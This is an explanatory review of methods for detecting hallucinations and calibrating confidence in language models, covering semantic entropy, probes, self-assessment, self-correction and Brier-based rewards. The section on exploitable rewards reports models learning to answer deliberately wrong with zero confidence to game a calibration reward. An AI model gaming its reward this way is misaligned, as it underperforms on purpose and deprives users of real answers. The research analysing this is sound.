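Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies across samples, regardless of wording. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and a 2024 *Nature* article by the same three and Jannik Kossen established it as a hallucination detector. According to the summary in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), the article showed that the method detects confabulations, a subset of hallucinations, and also works on unseen questions. Confabulations are arbitrary false answers that tend to change from one sample to the next.

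The detector starts by putting the same question to the model several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and then groups the answers by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that the *Nature* study used a language-inference model to compare each new answer with one representative of every existing group. The answer joins a group if it and the representative imply each other; otherwise, it starts a new group. For example, "It opened in May 1931" implies "It opened in 1931", but not the reverse, so a strict comparison puts them in separate groups.

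The last step computes the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, p_k is the share of the answers that fall into group k, and

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Here are ten sampled answers to the bakery question.

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | "1931", "In 1931", "It opened in 1931", "The year was 1931", "The bakery opened in 1931" | 0.5 | 0.35 |
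| 1928 | "1928", "In 1928", "It opened in 1928" | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1946 | "1946", "It opened in 1946" | 0.2 | 0.32 |

The semantic entropy is 1.03. It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10 = 2.30 if each had a different meaning. Entropy computed over exact wordings would be 2.30 here, because no two answers are worded identically. It would also be 2.30 for ten differently worded answers that all name Paris, even though their semantic entropy is zero.

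If a model answers "1931" in all ten samples, its semantic entropy is zero, whether or not it has any basis for the date. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) found that, among questions where the model hallucinated, the share whose samples were all grouped as having the same meaning ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on summaries of financial documents. Comparing whole summaries may miss a difference in a single figure.

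Token probabilities helped detect some of the hallucinations that semantic entropy missed. In these one-group cases, typical token-level uncertainty was higher for hallucinations than for sound answers on six of seven datasets. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, scored below the median for sound answers. An uninformative signal would put about 50% of them there, so token probabilities did not help where the figure reached 56%.

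The results of semantic entropy also depend on the sampling temperature. When the temperature is close to zero, every sample is the same and the method can't work. Generating ten samples also takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and comparing their meanings takes more. *The Alignment Paradox* found that semantic entropy's ability to detect errors dropped to chance after post-training, but other studies have obtained a useful signal from post-trained models.

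### Activation probes

A network computes its token probabilities from the activations of its last layer, so the activations must contain at least as much information as the probabilities. Liang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a mathematics question given to a small Qwen model. The sampled answers gave the same wrong result, so their semantic entropy was low, but the model's activations were close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

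A probe is a small classifier that looks for such patterns. To train one, a developer runs the language model on many questions, marks the answers right or wrong, and saves the hidden state, which is the list of activations at one layer for one token. A linear probe turns a hidden state h into a probability of error,

p = σ(w·h + b),

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until wrong answers tend to get a high p and right ones a low p. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, and the probe had learned w = (2, −1) and b = −1, the sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p would be 0.82. In Llama-3.1-8B each hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The weights of the language model itself stay fixed.

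Most early probes judged short answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a probe for long answers, which mix true and false details. The probe scores every token as the model generates it. To get training labels, the researchers had models answer thousands of prompts about people, court cases, scientific topics and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date and reference in the answers and marked it as supported or not.

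When a label covers a whole phrase, such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token is wrong. The probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score, so part of the training loss uses only the highest score in each phrase. This part is low if at least one token in a false phrase scores high, or if every token in a true phrase scores low. Training starts with the token-by-token loss and gradually shifts to this phrase-level loss.

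On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also trained LoRA weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, adapted to long text, reached 0.71. Given a false detail and a true one, the linear probe still rates the true one as more doubtful about one time in eight.

The labels also limit what these scores can show. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled details. When the researchers planted known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details. It labelled details as hallucinated when there was too little evidence online, which may train a probe to flag true but obscure facts.

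Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, since it reads activations that the model has already computed. Most of the effort goes into obtaining labelled answers to train it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) also counts the work of choosing a layer, training the classifier and installing software to capture the activations, and asks whether all this work is worthwhile if a method based on outputs does as well. Obeso and colleagues found that labelled answers from one model can train effective probes for others, which reduces the labelling needed, so they published their datasets.

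### Distance from familiar inputs

A novelty detector tries to measure how unlike the training data an input is. The developer passes reference examples through the network and saves their embeddings, the lists of activations that represent each text. These form a cloud with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding h is

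d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)].

It measures distance in standard deviations. If the reference examples average 10 on some dimension with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away. If the standard deviation were 6, the same value would be one standard deviation away.

The pirate question probably lies far from such a cloud and the bakery question close to it, but the model can answer only the pirate question. There is therefore little reason to expect distance to detect invented facts, and in practice it rarely does. Agnimo and colleagues tested three detectors of this kind on 12 combinations of dataset and model. The standard Mahalanobis distance and a variant that accounts for a background collection of text were each among the five worst signals in 10 of the 12. The researchers suggest that a hallucinated answer need not look unusual, because the model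 wrote it in the same way as its other answers.

Developers can still use a high distance as a sign that users have started sending a different kind of text, which is a good reason to repeat the accuracy tests. But they shouldn't use it to decide which individual answers to trust.

In the detector *HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025), "shift" refers to the change in a token's representation between one layer of the network and another. The detector feeds measurements of this change, along with token probabilities, into a classifier. It does not test whether the inputs differ from the training data.

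### When the kind of question changes

Most tests of these signals use questions with a single right answer, but real users also ask other kinds. To test the signals on those too, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three related questions for *Why Don't You Know?*. One question in each set had a single correct answer. Another asked for any one of several correct answers, such as one of the two factions in the English Civil War. The third left out so much context that the model would have to ask what the user meant.

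The researchers tested 16 uncertainty methods on five post-trained models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Their measure, the prediction–rejection ratio, shows how much accuracy improves when a system discards the most doubtful answers first. A value of 0 is no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 matches a perfect ranking. These are averages over the five models:

| Signal | Single answer | Several right answers | Single answer and ambiguous | All three |
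|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

(Semantic density compares the meanings of sampled answers by degree instead of sorting them into groups.)

All 16 methods ranked answers less accurately when the questions changed. Semantic density, which did best on single-answer questions, lost more accuracy than most. Goloburda and colleagues attribute the losses to two opposite effects. One is that correct answers look doubtful because there are many of them. If a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert and the model knows eight equally good examples, each gets a probability of 12.5%. The sampled answers also disagree, and their semantic entropy is ln 8 = 2.08, double that of the bakery guesses in the table above.

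Ambiguous questions have the opposite effect. Asked "When did the war end?", a model may assume the Second World War every time and answer "1945" with high probability. The signals then indicate little uncertainty, although the user may have meant another war. The models in the study almost never asked for clarification. The grader marked any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. Many users would be less strict, since the most natural reading is sometimes the one they meant, so the results may somewhat overstate this failure.

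A developer can't easily avoid the problem by choosing the signal that performs best on one test. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 signals separately for each task and found that the rankings hardly agreed. With the model held fixed, the average rank correlation between tasks was between 0.09 and 0.13, so two signals kept the same order from one task to another only about 55% of the time. The rankings changed less between models, at least for questions answered from memory, where the correlation was about 0.7.

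Their hardest task was to judge whether an answer stayed faithful to a supplied document. For Llama-2-13B, the best predictor of a hallucination was the number of tokens in the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. Longer answers have more room for errors, so a detector that responds to length can appear to detect errors without checking any claim. Among answers of similar length, the token count was nearly useless as a predictor.

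Users also ask about things that don't exist. In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Factual Generation of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2026) asked four models for biographies of people with invented names. They argue that a single uncertainty score for a whole text can stay low even when individual facts in it are false. Their method, which scores facts separately and then combines the scores, raised the AUROC by 0.1 to 0.2 over the best existing method.

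The test has only 77 questions, and more than half of the names are slight misspellings of real ones, such as "Albert Einstan". A model that responds with Einstein's biography has arguably corrected a typing error. The test also measured how well the method detects whether the model refused or went along with the request, so these results don't show how well the method separates true facts from false ones in an ordinary biography.

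### Probes on new data

A probe learns whatever distinguishes the right answers from the wrong ones in its training data, which may be something other than correctness. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found an example in RAGTruth, a dataset with three tasks: summarising a text, answering questions from a passage, and turning structured data into prose. Annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers to the structured-data task but in only about half of its other answers, so a probe could partly predict hallucinations by recognising the task.

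The researchers then tried a rule that flags every answer to the structured-data task and no others. It reached an AUROC of 0.71 without using the content of the answers. Published detectors that use internal activations scored between 0.70 and 0.75 on the same data. A linear probe could identify the structured-data task perfectly from the activations, so a detector trained on all three tasks could score well just by identifying that task.

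A simple linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole and between 0.64 and 0.69 within each task. When the researchers trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its AUROC was 0.51. More elaborate detectors also scored close to chance, as did detectors trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth. Some of these detectors would therefore fail when a developer started using them on a new kind of request.

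Other probes have worked better. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), a preprint from the company Efficient Computation, studied errors in using information from the prompt. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight tasks, added random tokens as a distraction, and asked for the task paired with one of the nouns. The researchers trained a probe to read the correct task from the model's hidden state. If the probe disagreed with the model's answer, they treated the answer as suspect, especially if the probe was confident.

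On 16 small and medium-sized models, this score raised the AUROC by 0.079 over the model's own confidence. The gain over the entropy of the model's output probabilities was only 0.025 and could be due to chance. The probe's confidence alone added nothing, because a probe can identify the right task with high confidence while the model gives the wrong one.

The researchers then froze the probe and tested it on six models, changing one thing at a time. They used new words, distracting prose the probe had not seen, or a different amount of distracting material. The probe outperformed the model's confidence on all six models under each change, by an average of 0.100. When they made two changes at once, it still did better on five of the six.

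These results show that retraining isn't always necessary. But the probe's advantage over the model's own confidence can grow because that confidence becomes a less reliable signal, even if the probe doesn't improve. The task was also artificial, with one-word answers supplied in the prompt, so the results don't show that the same probe would catch an invented birthday.

Obeso and colleagues tested a more realistic kind of transfer. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short trivia questions, but probes trained on short answers did much worse on long answers. Although the training labels covered only names, dates and similar details, the probes could also detect wrong answers to mathematics problems. The breadth of the prompts may explain why these probes transferred when Dubanowska and colleagues' did not, but this is a guess because the two teams used different test sets. A developer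 should at least compare a probe with crude rules based on task or length, and test it on data from a different source.

### Errors that resemble knowledge

Obeso and colleagues' results suggest that a model's activations contain a strong sign of error. *The Alignment Paradox* suggests the opposite for confident errors, because the top token's lead over the runner-up grew through the layers in almost the same way for right and wrong answers. The results conflict partly because the two studies measured different things. The lead is one number per layer, while a probe combines thousands of numbers, so the hidden state could contain a sign of error that the lead doesn't show.

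Detection also depends on the type of error, as Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual statements and divided the wrong completions into two groups. If a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", it may have no information about her and be guessing a plausible city. If it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", it is drawing on a strong association, since he lived and worked there, but he was born in Honolulu.

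To separate the groups, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For Llama-3-8B, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. They then tested how well several signals could tell each group from correct answers, with these AUROC values:

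| Signal in Llama-3-8B | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The probes were very good at detecting guesses about unknown people but poor at detecting false associations, for which token probability also did no better than chance. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and that recalling a false association looks much like recalling a fact. Gemma's known-name features fit this conclusion, since they stayed active even when the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai.

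The researchers sorted the errors partly by blocking attention to the name, so some resemblance between associated errors and correct answers was inevitable. As a check, they also disturbed the activations at the name and at the last token. Correct answers and associated errors again responded in similar ways.

A detector's overall score therefore depends on the mix of errors in the test. Associated errors were 16% of Llama-3-8B's errors overall, but about 29% of those on the most popular subjects. Many users ask mainly about well-known people and places, so a larger share of the errors they see may be ones that probes miss. However, the confident errors in *The Alignment Paradox* were most common on fairly obscure subjects, so they can't all be false associations of this kind.

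Errors in reading the prompt differ again, because the right answer is available to the model. Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how often the probe could find the correct task in trials where the model gave the wrong one. On average, the probe succeeded about 20 percentage points more often than the 12.5% expected from choosing at random among the eight tasks in the prompt. The hidden state therefore sometimes contained the correct task even though it did not determine the model's answer. A model that associates Obama with Chicago may not have the correct answer in its hidden state at all.

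### Stability and truth

*Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty methods for language models are a form of unsupervised clustering. Semantic entropy clusters answers by meaning, and other methods do much the same with graphs of similar answers. The paper applies the argument more loosely to P(True), which it says tests whether an answer falls within a high-confidence region of the model's activations. In each case, the score depends only on the model's own output or internal state, so it can show that an answer is stable but does not check it against the facts.

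They support this with an experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, which compared the 10% of questions that each of three methods rated most uncertain. Semantic entropy and a graph-based method shared only about 24% of these questions, and semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15%. Two random selections would share 10%. If all three methods measured the same uncertainty, their selections should overlap much more. The low overlap also makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that the methods are "philosophically identical".

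Chen and colleagues argue that, for safety, a confidence score should separate right answers from wrong ones, because people rely on it to do so. One objection is that uncertainty is supposed to describe what a model believes, so if the model firmly believes something false, a high score is accurate and the fault lies with the training. Chen and colleagues accept that this definition is useful for research, but not for safety. Researchers who evaluate these methods by AUROC already use the safety standard, because AUROC compares the score with whether answers are correct.

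The stability of a model's answers is useful evidence of their truth, even though stability and truth are not the same thing. A model that lacks a fact often gives different guesses, while one that knows it usually repeats the right answer. In Goloburda and colleagues' tests with single-answer questions, discarding the least stable answers, as measured by semantic entropy, achieved 59% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would have brought.

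Chen and colleagues respond that averages like this mostly reflect easy cases. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are wrong, and 80 of the wrong ones vary between samples while the other 20 are as stable as the correct answers. Semantic entropy ranks the 80 above every correct answer and ties the 20 with the correct answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Yet it cannot flag any of the 20 without also flagging all 900 correct answers. Chen and colleagues would therefore judge a detector by how many errors it catches while raising almost no false alarms. Under that constraint, semantic entropy would catch the 80 errors that vary but miss the 20 stable ones.

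The objection applies to stable errors, but the methods can still be useful for other errors. The objection matters more when stable errors are common, and post-training appears to make them more common.

Chen and colleagues exempt supervised probes from their criticism because probes learn from answers checked against the facts. They also exempt token-level entropy, which involves no clustering, though they consider it a poor signal for free-form text. The exemption for probes is too generous, because the labels establish what is true only for the questions and the time they cover. If a developer trains a probe before an election, the labels mark the current mayor's name as correct. If a new mayor then wins, the frozen model still recalls the old name in the same way, so its activations give the probe no sign that the answer is now wrong.

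## Asking the model to judge its own answers

Anyone who can send a model a message can ask how sure it is of its answer, without access to its activations or a collection of labelled errors. But the same weights produce both the answer and the judgment. If a model invents 1931 as the year a village bakery opened, it may judge that date correct for the same reason it wrote it.

### Three forms of self-assessment

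Two of the main forms of self-evaluation come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. In the first form, the model answers a question and is then asked, in a second prompt that repeats the question and the proposed answer, whether the answer is true or false. The probability it gives to "True" is called P(True). Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated, but with twenty examples its calibration was reasonably good. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

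The second form, P(IK), is the probability that "I know" the answer, which the model predicts before answering. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output to the network to predict this probability and fine-tuned the whole model on trivia questions. For each question they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "known" and 10 labelled "unknown", so the network learned to predict its own success rate.

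In the third form, the model states its confidence as a percentage or in words such as "highly likely". Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this on preference-trained models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Here are the calibration errors (ECE) for the ChatGPT model of June 2023:

| Signal | Trivia | Science exams | Common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
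| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Stated probability, best of four guesses | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the model had to list four guesses with a probability for each, and the most likely one counted as its answer. Psychologists have found that people also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Reasoning at length before answering did not improve the probabilities the model stated. The last column shows results on TruthfulQA, whose questions often elicit popular false beliefs, and the error there was large even with the best prompt.

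### Stated confidence in recent models

The newest models differ widely. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from 2026, found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90% or more. On the audit's ordinary questions, those high-confidence answers averaged 98.5% confidence but were right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of scores and was close to calibrated on the same questions, but it was mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried.

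*ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and was consistently underconfident, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Two models did better than the human tester, but there was only one tester and the private test was small. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

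*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when newer commercial models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judge whether a text is faithful to its source, their verdicts agree better with their stated confidence than the previous generation's did. A model can be consistent in this way and still be wrong. Among small models, stated confidence is often close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better than their stated confidence does.

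### Why judging can be easier than answering

Judging an answer can be easier for a model than producing one, because the proposed answer gives it something specific to compare with what it has stored. Similarly, a person who cannot recall the name of a film's director may still recognise it in a list. Judging also avoids the problem of wording, since P(True) expresses the verdict in a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found that answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than answers in general, and that this gap widened with model size. Kalai and colleagues' bound, which relates a base model's rate of false statements to its errors as a judge, is consistent with judging being the easier task.

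Yet a model judging its own answer is judging text it already found probable. The association that leads a model to give Obama's birthplace as Chicago is still present when someone asks it whether Chicago is right. Kadavath and colleagues saw signs of this difficulty. Models of every size found it easier to judge answers sampled from smaller models, whose mistakes are presumably cruder. The models could compare several candidate answers well, but they did much worse on multiple-choice questions when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, and they chose it too rarely.

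Post-training makes models more inclined to approve the answers they judge. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open models for their confidence in each of the four options of exam questions, three of which were wrong. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the expected calibration error (ECE) of P(True) was 0.04 before post-training and 0.32 after it, in the chat format. When the post-trained model stated a percentage instead, the ECE was 0.68. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%, while only 25% of the answers were right.

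P(True) was better calibrated than stated percentages in all six post-trained models, the reverse of Tian and colleagues' result. The two studies used different models and asked about different answers. Tian and colleagues asked only about answers the model had chosen, and they had to estimate P(True) from a few samples because most of the companies did not disclose token probabilities.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as the model's own response, or in the user's message. Confidence was higher for the "own" answer by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. They call this an ownership bias and suggest countering it by presenting the model's answer as if the user had proposed it.

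The remedy reduced the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the model expressed its confidence. Because three-quarters of the answers were wrong, lowering all of an overconfident model's confidence scores will improve the ECE in this test. The reduction is useful, but it does not show that the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Asking for a revision

In self-correction, the model reviews its answer and may replace it, rather than only scoring it. Researchers call this intrinsic when the model receives no outside information. A 2023 study by Jie Huang and colleagues found that models frequently failed to improve their reasoning this way. Later surveys noted that some experiments that reported success had used the correct answers to decide when the model should revise.

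*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on five newer models. One task was SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Another was a set of multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require expert knowledge. The paper reports losses as a share of all questions. In the table, they are recalculated as a share of the answers that were right at first.

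| Model | SAT accuracy | Right SAT answers lost | Exam accuracy | Right exam answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 6% | 9.5% → 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 0% | 11% → 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 0.5% | 13.5% → 20% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 0.7% | 16.5% → 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro | 97% → 100% | 0% | 34% → 35% | 27% |

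(The Gemini Pro row combines two versions, 3 Pro Preview for SAT and 2.5 Pro for the exam.)

Accuracy rose in every case, though on the exam only DeepSeek's and Flash Lite's gains were statistically significant. Yet four of the five models abandoned more than half of the exam answers they had got right. Many of those answers were probably lucky guesses, given how low the accuracy was, and a model that guesses again will lose most of its correct guesses and gain some others. On SAT, a model can check its solution against the formula, so it has a reason to keep a correct one.

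The exam figures also show why earlier studies could report large gains. Flash Lite corrected wrong answers on 15.5% of the questions and changed right answers to wrong ones on 8.5%. If someone had told it to revise only its wrong answers, and it had corrected the same ones, its accuracy would have risen to 32% instead of 23.5%. In ordinary use, nobody can give that instruction because it requires knowing the correct answers.

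Models sometimes revise their answers merely because they are prompted to. In a word game where one player gives clues to another, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell. None of the other models did this, and Haiku did not do it on other tasks.

Stronger models have less to gain from reviewing their answers, but the evidence on whether they are worse at correcting their own errors is mixed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a higher share of their errors, apparently because stronger models make deeper errors. In Stav and colleagues' data, Gemini Pro corrected only 9% of its errors on open-ended reasoning problems, compared with 24% for Flash Lite. On SAT, however, Gemini Pro corrected all of its errors, while Mistral corrected half.

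Checking an answer becomes a different task when outside information is available. A program can evaluate a logical formula or run a piece of code and report exactly what failed. For a fact, a search can find the parish archive, which may contradict "1931" when asking the model again would not. Even partial information can help. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which models corrected their reasoning better once they were given the error's location. The improvement in these cases comes from the whole system, as Stav and colleagues note, and does not show that the model can recognise its own mistakes.

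### Why a squared penalty rewards honesty

A developer can also train a model to report its confidence accurately. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right and states a confidence c. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the expected reward is p whether c is 99% or 10%.

Now pay the model the negative Brier score, −(c − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0. With probability p it receives −(1 − c)², and otherwise −c². The expected reward is

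−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = −c² + 2pc − p = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, and the squared term is zero only when c = p. The model therefore gets the highest average score by stating its true probability of being right. If that probability is 70%, stating 70% scores −0.21 on average and stating 100% scores −0.30.

Scoring rules with this property are called proper, but some sensible-looking penalties are not. For example, if the penalty is the absolute difference, the reward is −|c − correct| and the expected reward is −p + (2p − 1)c. This increases with c when p is above one half, so the same model would maximize its expected reward by claiming 100% confidence.

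The Brier score alone has a flaw as a training signal. When the model reports honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when p is 1 but also when p is 0. A model can collect the maximum on every question by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding the reward for correctness:

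R = correct − (c − correct)².

An honest model's expected reward is now p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model gains most by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

Putting too much weight on the Brier term can make a deliberate error score better than an honest attempt. If the term counts double, the expected reward for an honest attempt is p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a question with a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt would earn −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would earn 0.

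### What the Brier reward achieves

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two Wikipedia passages. They supplied both, one or neither of these passages, mixed with irrelevant passages, so many questions lacked the necessary evidence. The model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and stated its confidence as a number. Damani and colleagues then tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

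| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On the other datasets, the calibration error was seven times as large, though still less than half the error from training on correctness alone. AUROC barely changed between the two settings, so the model ranked its answers about as well on new material as on familiar material, but its confidence scores were less well calibrated. A developer with some labelled examples from the new domain could therefore correct much of the error by rescaling the scores.

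Training on mathematics showed the same pattern more weakly. ECE rose from 0.10 on mathematics to 0.25 elsewhere, and AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Brief supervised fine-tuning beforehand on written analyses of uncertainty reduced ECE outside mathematics to 0.18, but accuracy there dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Most of the benefit came from the reward and little from the instruction to think about uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the instruction. Outside HotpotQA, when the model gave several incompatible answers to one question across samples, its stated confidence in them also often added up to more than 100%.

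*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) has the model list several answers in one response, each with its own confidence and Brier penalty. In the paper's example, the model considers a patient's symptoms and lists tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can be acceptable, 77% of the listed diagnoses were correct, compared with 65% when a single-answer model produced three separate samples. However, the first diagnosis on the list was correct less often, at 43% against 55%.

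### Rewards that models can exploit

Damani and colleagues found no clear case of a model learning to answer wrongly in order to look well calibrated, but Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found one in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They compared rewards on three small models, chiefly Qwen 2.5 3B, and tested the models on the kinds of question used in training. Accuracy fell to nearly zero when the reward was the Brier score alone or the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule.

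Doubling the Brier term reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions than on easy ones. On a variant of HotpotQA with missing passages, Qwen's accuracy on easy questions was 53%, compared with 63% after training on correctness alone. On hard questions it was 10%, compared with 21%. The calculation predicts this pattern, since a deliberate error increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is below one half. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell almost to zero. Some of the trained models responded "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. With the two terms weighted equally, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training on most of the datasets.

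Tan and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this: an honest model's expected reward must never fall as its chance of being right increases. Many rewards satisfy this condition, and they differ in whether they penalize a small overstatement of confidence more than an equal understatement. In theory this difference shouldn't matter, because the model still does best by stating its exact chance of being right. But the trained models leaned toward the error with the smaller penalty, which gives a developer some control over whether they overstate or understate their confidence.

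### Rewarding agreement in meaning

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, object to relying on a model's stated confidence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with Damani's reward and found that the model often gave different confidence scores to the same answer when it was worded differently. Their method instead trains the model so that its samples agree when they are right and disagree when they are wrong, then uses semantic entropy to estimate confidence without a stated score.

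The model produces eight answers to each question. Alongside the usual reward for correctness, a right answer earns the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree. Suppose three answers correctly say 1928, four say 1931 and one says 1946. Each right answer agrees with two of the other seven and earns 0.29. Each 1931 answer disagrees with four and earns 0.57, while the single 1946 answer disagrees with all seven and earns 1. The agreement term by itself would favour the isolated error, so the correctness reward has to come first, and the weight of the agreement term grows during training. Among wrong answers, the repeated one earns least, which discourages stable errors.

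Yu and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on that and three other question sets. Each cell below gives the value before training, after training with Damani's reward, and after training with the semantic reward. The values for the other sets are averages calculated from the published results.

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
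| Llama | 0.29 / 0.18 / 0.10 | 0.13 / 0.16 / 0.11 | 0.76 / 0.71 / 0.81 |
| Qwen | 0.31 / 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.69 / 0.85 |
| Mistral | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.18 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.73 / 0.68 / 0.78 |

The semantic reward improved every value, and for all three models the gain was smaller outside HotpotQA than on it. The middle values are harder to interpret because they use stated confidence while the others use semantic entropy, so part of the difference between the two rewards may come from the measurement method. The semantic score also requires several samples per question, whereas a stated number requires one.

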